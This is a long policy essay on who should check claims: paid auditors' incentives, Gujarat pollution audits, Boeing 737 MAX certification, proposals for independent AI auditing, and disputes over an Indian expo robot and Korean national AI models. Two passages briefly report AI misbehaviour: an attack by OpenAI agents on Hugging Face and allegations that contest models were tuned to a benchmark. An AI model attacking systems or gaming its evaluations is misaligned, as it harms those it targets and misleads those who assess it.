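Mathematicians can avoid most of these problems by using machine-checkable proofs. Such a proof states every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each one follows from the rules. An unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied proofs of this kind. Taylor points out that anyone can download and verify them in minutes.

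One valid proof is enough, so the checker needs no held-out data or large sample. The result doesn't depend on whether the model recognised a test, how many attempts failed first or who paid for the work. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but this usually takes much less work than checking a long proof by hand.

Engineers can prove some properties of software in the same way, for example that a program never reads memory outside its own area. Proving that the letter software misses fewer than 1 in 100 urgent letters would require a formal definition of an urgent letter, and the two doctors who label the letters sometimes disagree about which are urgent.

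## Who appoints, pays and supervises the checker

Who pays the checker hardly matters for a machine-checkable proof, but most other checks involve judgement. The tester of the letter software decides which letters to include, and a reviewer decides whether a gap in the file is serious. If the vendor chose and pays the checker, these decisions can favour the vendor without anyone lying.

### Why a paid checker may be lenient

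Suppose a laboratory makes a profit of €20,000 a year from a client and expects to keep the client for five years. The client submits a bad product. If the laboratory fails it, there is a 60% chance that the client will leave, so failing it costs the laboratory €60,000 on average. Passing it costs nothing unless someone finds out. If the laboratory would then lose its accreditation, worth €1 million, passing the product is more profitable whenever the chance of being caught is below 6%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a laboratory that nobody re-checks has little financial reason to be strict.

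A reputation for leniency can hurt or help a laboratory. Buyers may learn to distrust its certificates, but makers with weak products may seek it out, and makers usually know more about laboratories than buyers do.

Credit ratings provide some evidence, because the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial even if they try. If they are right, removing dishonest auditors won't be enough to prevent bias.

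### Changing the incentive

Accreditation gives the laboratory a status it can lose. An accreditation body examines the laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures, and may send it samples whose correct results are already known. But the laboratory's clients still choose and pay it. The German certifier that approved PIP's breast implants was also an officially designated body.

Under rotation, a client has to change checkers after a set period, which makes each client worth less to the checker. If the invented laboratory could keep a client for only three years, an honest failing verdict would cost it €36,000, and leniency would pay only if the chance of being caught were below 3.6%. The drawback of rotation is that each new checker has to learn how the client works.

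Random assignment and pooled fees go further because an outside body picks the laboratory and pays it a set fee from a common fund, so the laboratory no longer loses a client by failing a product. But it could still accept a bribe, or take the fee and skip the tests. Re-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the tests, deal with both. If the chance of being caught were 20%, the invented laboratory's expected loss from passing a bad product would be €200,000.

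### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested these ideas in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors already had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

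The factories still chose and paid their auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, or $480, for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system with four parts:

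- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The researchers also sent the engineers to some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59% above it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

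Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system than among those under the old. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punishes most harshly.

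Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement. This is strong evidence that the terms of the job affected honesty.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could bribe an assigned auditor if no one re-checked the auditor's work. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring auditors business. And even an assigned auditor would have reason to cut corners if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just under the limit,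 where the engineers found 14%.

In 2025 India issued national rules under which an agency certifies environmental auditors and the auditors are randomly assigned to factories, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025).

### Accredited laboratories with the wrong owners

Accreditation bodies look at how a laboratory works, but a regulator may also care who owns it. The FCC, the American communications regulator, relies on accredited laboratories to test phones and Wi-Fi routers. It estimates that laboratories in China test about three-quarters of the electronics bound for the United States. The Chinese government or companies on American security lists owned or controlled some of these laboratories. A company on the FCC's list of national-security threats could therefore have run a laboratory that approved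 other makers' equipment.

In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories and certification bodies owned or controlled by such entities, and required the rest to disclose their owners. In September it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled.

The FCC did not have to show that any of them had falsified a test. Ownership is easier to prove than bias, which could take a regulator years to establish. But the rule can cause an honest laboratory to lose its business, and it does not stop a privately owned laboratory from favoring its clients. The FCC kept the usual arrangement, in which makers choose and pay their laboratories.

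### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft, but it lets makers' own engineers do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

Since 2009 Boeing had chosen, paid and managed the engineers who acted for the FAA. About 1,500 of its employees had this role, and roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw them. To certify an aircraft, its maker writes a set of plans, each explaining how it will show that one part of the design meets the rules. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing.

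The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could repeatedly move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, based on a single sensor's reading.

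The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing did not send certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decide how much training pilots need told the inspector general that they didn't. The FAA also agreed to a request from Boeing's chief technical pilot to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised one airline $1 million off each aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator sessions.

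In 2013, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS, flight-control software for the 737 MAX, as a new function would mean more certification work and training. Congressional investigators found that a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA agreed to a plan to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the engineers in that role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

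In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. The pilots tried to counter the software, but the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

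In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who set training requirements. A jury acquitted one of the two, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

Flying became much safer over decades in which manufacturers' engineers did much of the checking, so these events don't show that delegation always fails. But the FAA's system depended on Boeing telling it what had changed, and on Boeing employees raising objections that could delay their employer's most important product. The FAA itself decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash, so public employees can also be too lenient.

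Congress changed the system in December 2020. Makers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA has to review critical design features before it can delegate their approval. The FAA must also approve each engineer who acts for it, and a manager who interferes with the engineer's work can face a penalty. These engineers still work for Boeing. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against them harder but still possible.

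### Designs for AI

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. It calls for an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether a developer's safety controls work, and for an independent board committee to receive the findings, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them.

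The proposals to replace this arrangement differ mainly in how much control they leave with the developer.

| Design | Who pays | Who picks the checker | Who can withdraw recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody, since there is no formal recognition |
| Clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | Presumably the clearinghouse, as the accreditor |
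| Supervisor of auditors | The developer pays its auditor, and a levy could fund the supervisor | The developer | The supervisor |
| UK assurance market | The customer, often the developer | The customer | Nobody yet, but a professional certifier could later |
| Licensed private verifiers | Probably the developer | Probably the developer, from a list of licensed firms | The government that issues the licence |
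| Direct government testing | Taxpayers | The government | Nobody outside the government |

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the system closest to Gujarat's, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the field through industry fees. Assigning auditors removes their reason to please a particular developer. But the fees are optional, so a developer that expects a bad report could stay out unless a law or its customers required an audit. The clearinghouse would also need to repeat some of its auditors' tests, since Gujarat's assigned auditors knew that someone might repeat theirs.

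Another plan, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would have an independent non-profit run a pooled fund. This could ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Assessors would have to show that they have experience testing AI systems for weaknesses and that their own security is good.

Brundage and colleagues want a supervisor of auditors modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American companies. Congress created that body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In one year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The board inspects audit firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. A levy on those companies funds the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints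 its members and approves its rules.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors under this system. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress required only rotation of the partners in charge of an audit. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspections are a weaker deterrent when auditors know which audits will be inspected. KPMG, a large firm, paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after using leaked information about which of its audits the board would inspect.

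Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, which suggests they don't expect supervision alone to be enough.

The British government planned to develop a market for AI assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the existing market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and projected £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Independent third parties made up only a small part of the market. The department planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and possibly add professional certification later, and it set aside £11 million for new assurance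 methods. It considered formal accreditation of assurance firms premature while standards were still developing. This approach might produce more competent checkers, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because customers still choose and pay them. The government's website now labels the roadmap a publication of the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026. The label doesn't cancel the plan, but the next government doesn't have to carry it out.

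Under the fourth design, a government licenses private verifiers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version in 2023 in which companies would have to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator of their choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification. Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit*, a software company's blog post, describes a draft bill under which state-licensed firms would audit large developers twice a year and could have no direct business relationship with them. Taken literally, this would stop developers from hiring their own verifiers, so someone else would have to pay the verifiers or assign them. If developers can choose their verifiers, the verifiers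 may compete by being lenient, and the licensing authority has to be willing to revoke licences.

Direct government testing removes the commercial conflict of interest. The accountancy firm EY reports that in May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, made voluntary agreements with several developers to test their models before release. An executive order in June formalised such reviews, but they remain voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the process can withdraw.

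### Objections and replies

A shortage of qualified people would affect every design. Random assignment achieves little if only three firms can do the work, and the best-qualified people often come from the companies they would check. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a lead outside investigator of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from the leading AI companies.

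METR's funding policy removes the most direct conflict, but disclosure can't do much about friendships or future jobs. Waiting periods help with jobs, but they shrink the pool of experts. Auditors could form teams, as Brundage and colleagues suggest, so that fewer people need every skill. Desai adds that it takes both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to audit a company's controls, and that being one doesn't qualify anyone as the other. A team could also include someone without ties to the industry.

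AI audits are also harder to re-check than smoke measurements. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Two honest auditors may therefore disagree about whether a model is safe. A supervisor could start by re-checking the parts that have a definite answer, such as by repeating a test on the same version or confirming that a safeguard was switched on. It could pay accuracy bonuses only for those parts, because a bonus for agreement on matters of judgement would encourage auditors to copy each other.

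Developers have good reasons for secrecy, since a full report could expose trade secrets or help an attacker. *Independent Evaluations*, by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, also notes that pressure to open up to outsiders may make a company's internal reviews less candid. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see confidential material. The company's board would get the full report, and outsiders would get a summary. Company audits work this way, and the arrangement is reasonable if the auditor writes the summary and the developer can remove only truly sensitive material.

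Secrecy is harder to defend when the government is the tester. Its framework for reviewing models was ready by the deadline of 1 August 2026, but the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. In September a group of AI policy advocates urged the president to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies also faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption. Outsiders can't rule out corruption while the rules are secret, though the allegations aren't evidence of it. The government could publish its procedures and pass marks without revealing the test questions.

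Government testers may also come under political pressure, for example to approve a favoured company's model. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the testing. But its proposed clearinghouse would still answer to the government. The SEC forced out the accounting board's chair in 2021 and again in 2025, each time after a change of president, even though the board is a private non-profit. Fixed terms and published reasons for each assignment would make interference more visible, though they couldn't prevent it.

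The last objection is that insiders know more than any outsider. A White House official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise, and the administration favours letting the industry police itself. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Rivals have the expertise, but they also have reason to exaggerate faults, or to go easy on each other if they expect the same in return.

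Boeing's engineers also knew more about MCAS than the FAA did, and that knowledge didn't reach the officials who needed it. An outside auditor with access to staff and internal records can use insiders' knowledge without leaving the verdict to them. This works only if the developer is required to report changes made after the audit starts and its employees can contact the auditor without going through their managers.

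## Claims made at government events

The organisers of the India AI Impact Expo, which ran alongside the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, seem to have appointed neither inside nor outside checkers for the exhibits.

### The robot dog, in order

On Tuesday 17 February, the expo's second day, Neha Singh, who teaches communications at Galgotias University, told the state broadcaster DD News that the university's Centre of Excellence had developed Orion, a robot dog. According to Alt News (2026), an Indian fact-checking site, she also said that the university had invested more than 3.5 billion rupees in AI and engineered "India's first drone soccer arena" from end to end.

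Viewers soon recognised the dog as a Unitree Go2. The robot is sold in India and still carried its maker's branding, as Singh herself pointed out in The Statesman's *Galgotias University robodog row fallout*. Alt News then ran an image search on the football drone and found a very similar model on a South Korean company's website.

By then the IT ministry's account had posted part of the DD News report, and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had shared pictures of the robot in a post praising "Bharat's sovereign models" (Bharat is the Hindi name for India). Both posts disappeared, and DD News deleted its video. Business Today (2026) reported that the government's fact-checking unit said the minister had "nowhere stated" that the robot was Indian. That may be literally true, but people who saw the pictures beside those words would have assumed the robot was Indian.

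The university first denied that it had claimed to have built the dog. On Wednesday its staff left the stand after reports that someone had cut the power, though the university denied being ordered to leave, according to The Independent's *Indian university kicked out of AI summit for claiming Chinese robot dog*. Its registrar blamed a confusion of two words: "We didn't develop it. We worked on its development." That afternoon the university apologised, saying that Singh was "ill-informed" about the robot's origins and had no authority to speak to the press, and that it hadn't meant to mislead anyone (The Tribune's *Galgotias University apologises for 'confusion' at AI summit, says representative 'ill-informed'* (2026)).

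S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, told exhibitors not to display things that weren't their own. He declined to say whether the university was right or wrong and said the government just didn't want the controversy. Read literally, his instruction would stop a university from showing students' research on a robot it had bought, which is a legitimate exhibit. The trouble in New Delhi came from what Singh said about the dog, and a rule requiring exhibitors to state who made each item would have dealt with that. According to Rediff's *Galgotias University Removed from AI Expo* (2026), a junior minister later gave parliament this narrower reason, saying that organisers had removed the university for a misleading statement.

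### What the organisers checked

The expo's organiser, a government agency called Software Technology Parks of India (STPI), issued a 27-page manual for exhibitors. AKTU, a technical university in Lucknow, attached it to a circular, *Call for Nominations of AI-Based Startups for Exhibition* (2026). The manual limits the height of walls, bans helium balloons and provides for an inspection of all displays before opening. It has no rule about who made an exhibit or whether claims about it are true.

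For safety, the manual requires exhibitors to describe in writing any working exhibit with moving parts, which includes a walking robot. The organisers could have asked about the robot's origin by adding one line to this paperwork.

STPI allotted space to whoever booked first. The Tribune's *Bigger than IITs’, Galgotias’ stall raises eyebrows days after exit* (2026) reports that Galgotias took 155 square metres, more than four of the elite Indian Institutes of Technology and a research foundation combined. At the standard rate, the stand cost about 1.4 million rupees (roughly $16,000). The prime minister's office had advertised "over 300 curated exhibition pavilions" in PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Expo 2026 on 16th February* (2026). Visitors who read that could reasonably have believed someone had chosen the exhibits on merit.

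Some selection took place. STPI could reject applications. The Lucknow university promised that a competent team would screen the start-ups for its own pavilion, although it gave its colleges only five days to nominate them. But no official who explained the eviction mentioned any check that Galgotias had failed or evaded.

Russian state television had made a similar mistake in December 2018, when it praised a dancing robot at a youth forum in Yaroslavl. The robot was a man in a costume that anyone could buy. The forum's organisers reportedly hadn't presented him as a real robot, so vetting exhibitors more strictly wouldn't have helped, but a sign telling the camera crew that he was a performer in costume might have.

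### A similarity of 96.8%

South Korea's government had more at stake in its claims about where AI models were developed. In June 2025 it launched a contest to build a national foundation model, a large general model that others can adapt, and gave the chosen teams expensive computing power. The call for proposals required a model that Koreans had developed themselves, from design through the main training. Five teams presented their models to the public in Seoul on 30 December 2025.

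Two days later Ko Seok-hyun, who runs the AI company Sionic AI, alleged on LinkedIn that one of the five, the start-up Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that his evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters.

A language model passes numbers through dozens of layers, and LayerNorm parameters are scaling factors that it applies along the way. In these two models each set has 4,096 factors. They typically start at 1 and stay mostly positive during training. Ko compared the sets by cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way:

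cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows with the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles.

Suppose someone fills two lists with 4,096 independent random numbers each, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The product of two matching entries averages 1 × 1 = 1. The square of an entry averages 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, so each list, treated as a vector, has a length of about √(4,096 × 1.04). The cosine similarity is therefore close to 1/1.04, or 0.96, even though the lists are unrelated. Chance moves the result by only about 0.001. If the standard deviation is 0.182, the result is 0.968, which matches the figure in the accusation.

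Subtracting each list's average before comparing them fixes the problem and turns cosine similarity into the Pearson correlation. Independent lists then score about 0. Ko's company, Sionic AI, did this in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the original similarity as 0.99 rather than 96.8%. At their most similar layer, Solar and GLM had a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a correlation of only 0.02. Microsoft's Phi, which was developed independently, got about the same scores against both models. INTELLECT-3, which another company openly made by training GLM further, scored about 1.0 against GLM on both measures.

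Ko published his accusation without comparing the score with those of unrelated models. But the corrected test doesn't prove that Upstage was innocent, because LayerNorm parameters make up less than 0.0002% of Solar, and a copier could have replaced them and kept the rest.

Upstage's training records were better evidence. On 2 January the company invited people from the industry to a session in Seoul, broadcast it live on YouTube and opened the model's complete training record. Ko apologised the next day. He said he had wanted to raise the matter quickly, before he had finished cross-checking it.

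Researchers have since published more careful tests of a model's ancestry. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score, computed from the weights, that separated fine-tuned and compressed descendants from independently trained models. It still advises combining the score with release records and human review. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that models favour on 250 fixed questions. Models trained independently on identical data had a similarity of 0.48, while models fine-tuned from a shared base had 0.39, so a threshold low enough to catch the related models would also have caught the independent ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) raises the same doubt about methods that compare models' internal representations.

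### Naver's encoder

Another contestant, Naver Cloud, had used an encoder from the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder turns images or sound into signals a language model can process. This time outsiders found high scores on both cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, and Naver didn't dispute where the encoder came from. It compared the encoder to an optic nerve and its own model to the brain. The image encoder accounted for about 12% of the parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

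On 15 January 2026 the science ministry disqualified Naver. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, acknowledged that the company's technical report had mentioned the encoders and that their licences posed no problem. But Naver had used the encoders' weights unchanged, and the ministry expected teams to reset the weights and retrain the encoders on their own data (The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026)).

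The ministry's experts could establish this by reading Naver's papers. But the contest had lacked a clear definition of building a model "from scratch". About a week before the decision, a ministry official had said that there were no specific criteria for it. Ryu replied that the guidelines and information sessions had explained the idea and that, as far as he knew, Naver had never asked about the encoders. The wording of the call for proposals should have warned Naver, but it didn't say how much borrowed material was too much. If a contest disqualifies a team for something it disclosed, it also needs to check the teams that disclosed nothing, or it will reward teams for not disclosing.

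### How the contest scored the models

Teams had to meet an originality requirement to stay in the contest, whatever their score. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert assessment for 35 and user ratings for 25. In the first round, ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 specialist users tried services built on the models, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points. A second team, NC AI, was also eliminated, and the ministry admitted the start-up Motif Technologies to fill a vacant place.

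In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, whose model had the best result on the contest's main international benchmark, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31. Motif filed an objection. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the company wanted detailed scores and an explanation rather than reinstatement.

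The weighting of the scores explains some of the result. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points, according to a transcript of the ministry's briefing by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. Motif complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points, as would happen if the ministry simply divided the index by four. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, gives the gap between the best and worst teams as 5 points in user ratings and 2.4 in expert assessment. A team could therefore have a clear lead on the index and still finish last. Ryu said that Motif had done somewhat worse on usability and practical application.

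The ministry said the weights were a deliberate choice that the teams had accepted in advance, which is a fair answer to the complaint about the formula. Motif's other question, whether users had rated the models without knowing who made them, matters more. SK Telecom and LG are household names in Korea, and with gaps this small, a preference of two or three points for a familiar brand could decide who stays in. The ministry published the averages and gaps but not each team's scores, which made it hard for outsiders to judge.

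The ministry took more care in other respects. It drew 200 members of the public by lot from about 1,400 applicants and checked them for conflicts of interest, and 185 of them submitted ratings worth up to 10 points. Ryu said these ratings didn't change who advanced. After allegations that contestants had tuned their models to the benchmark, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, to investigate. The firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation, but it has some interest in that answer. A fresh set of unpublished questions would have been a better check.

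Motif's elimination stood. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reported in September that the government was reconsidering whether to hold the final evaluation. By October the third stage was under way with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, and the ministry expected to choose two finalists in February 2027. It also plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for more advanced models in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

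### Three checks for 300 exhibitors

If an organiser leaves these checks to the public, the answer may be wrong or come too late. Viewers in New Delhi reached the right answer within a day, for free, but the Go2 is a consumer product with many pictures online. In Seoul, the first outsider to look reached the wrong answer, and Upstage could clear itself quickly only because it had kept good records. Even a correct answer comes too late for a minister who has already posted the pictures.

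Digital India's *AI Moves from Labs to Life* (2026), the Indian government's page on the expo, reports more than 300 exhibitors, while the figure given to parliament was over 900. For an event with 300 exhibitors, the checks could work as follows, using estimated times and numbers of exhibits.

| Check | Exhibits | Who does it | When | Work per exhibit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement and public label | All 300 | The exhibitor signs, and the organiser's staff run an image search and look at the likely maker's website | With the application | 15 minutes |
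| Papers and parts list | About 30 that officials will visit or promote | An engineer from a public laboratory or university with no tie to the exhibitor | Two weeks before opening | Half a day |
| Witnessed live test | About 6 with record, safety or national-origin claims | Two testers whom the organiser appoints and pays out of stand fees | The week before opening | Two days |

The three checks would take about 10, 15 and 24 working days of staff time. At an invented rate of 20,000 rupees a day, they would cost just under 1 million rupees in total. Galgotias's stand by itself cost more than that, and the expo earned about 670 million rupees from exhibition space, according to *RTI reveals Rs 67 crore earned from India AI Impact Expo 2026* (Upadhyay, 2026). Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the checks would cost about 1.5% of that income.

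The signed statement is a short version of a maker's declaration, and a label on the stand gives its main points in large type. The label should use a fixed set of verbs, such as bought, assembled, modified, designed and trained, because "developed" can mean almost anything, as the Galgotias registrar showed. The label for the robot dog might have read: "Go2 robot, made by Unitree, China. Bought by the university. Students use it for research. A member of staff is steering it." Someone who knows the exhibit's technical history should sign the statement. Television crews and the person who talks to visitors then only need to read the label.

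The label for an AI model should name any existing model or weights that the exhibitor started from. It should list the borrowed parts and their share of the whole, instead of just saying whether the model is the exhibitor's own. For example, Naver could have written "image encoder from Alibaba, about 12% of parameters" and let visitors judge for themselves.

False labels should carry a penalty. STPI's manual already lets the organiser seal a stand that breaks the rules, and requires contractors who build stands to pay a deposit of 30,000 to 150,000 rupees in case they damage the hall. The organiser could take a similar deposit against false statements.

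Before a minister poses beside a robot or a ministry posts a video of it, an engineer should see the invoices and customs papers for the main parts, dated design files and photographs of earlier prototypes. She should also open the casing and compare what is inside with the parts list. For a model, she needs the technical report and the training logs, as the Korean experts had. Exhibitors who miss the deadline can still exhibit, but officials don't promote them. The organiser also gives the state broadcaster the list of reviewed exhibits, but can't stop reporters from interviewing other exhibitors.

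In a live test, the testers choose the tasks on the day from a range the exhibitor has announced. They record every attempt and publish the failures with the successes. They can't do this at the venue during set-up because there is too little time. In New Delhi, for example, exhibitors with standard stands got them at 11 a.m. the day before opening and had to finish by 4 p.m.

Rediff's *Indian Quadruped Robots Showcase Advanced Capabilities At Bengaluru Tech Summit* (2026) reported that Indian companies publicly raced their robot dogs at a technology summit in Bengaluru in November 2026, and that General Autonomy's robot, Param, won. A race like this compares speed fairly, but it doesn't show where a robot was made, since an imported robot with a new name could also have won.

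To test a claim of national origin, testers have to watch the team do something only the real developer could easily do. They might ask its engineers to rebuild the robot's control software from source code, change how the robot turns, load the new version and show the difference. For a language model, they can pick a version saved partway through training, ask the team to resume training from it and check that the result closely matches the next saved version. A team that had only downloaded a finished model and renamed it couldn't pass, although a thief with the complete records could.

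### What a demonstration can't show

A robot that completes its routine 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting through three shows in a row. Visitors who see those three shows will think it always works. Testers who ask for ten runs have about a 97% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

Visitors also can't see whether a person is controlling a robot. At a Tesla event in California in October 2024, humanoid robots chatted with guests and served drinks while employees elsewhere helped operate them. Organisers shouldn't ban remote control, because it is a sensible way to run an unfinished robot in a crowd, but the label should mention it. To check a claim that a machine acts on its own, testers should cut its network connection and send the staff out of the room.

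A few hours without an incident in an exhibition hall are weak evidence that a system is safe. The testers can confirm that an emergency stop works each time they press it, or that a robot halts when a dummy is moved in front of it. The exhibitor should claim only what the testers confirmed.

Testers can time a robot, but they can't establish by testing that a drone arena is India's first. Somebody has to search for earlier arenas, and a search that finds none supports only the claim that this is the first known.

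### The case for showing unfinished work

Exhibitors might object that these events exist to show unfinished work. A start-up brings a prototype to find customers, investors and criticism, and might not need to exhibit if it could already prove that the prototype worked. Testing could occupy its whole engineering team for two days in the week before the show, and a published failure could scare off the investors it hoped to meet there.

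This is a good argument against testing everyone, but under the design above, 294 of the 300 exhibitors would not be tested. An exhibitor can avoid the test by not claiming a record, a safety guarantee or national origin. The objection barely applies to the label, since "early prototype, works about half the time" is an acceptable entry. Such a label may protect honest start-ups, which otherwise have to compete for attention with neighbours who present plans as finished products.

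The organiser's description of the event also matters. The Indian prime minister's office said that the start-ups at the expo would show working solutions already in use. That would make it hard for the government to excuse a weak exhibit as work in progress.

Secrecy is a more practical worry, because a competitor can learn from a parts list who supplies a company and what it pays. The engineer who reads the list can sign a confidentiality agreement, and the public label needs to list only the makers of the main parts. A start-up that still objects can forgo the minister's visit.

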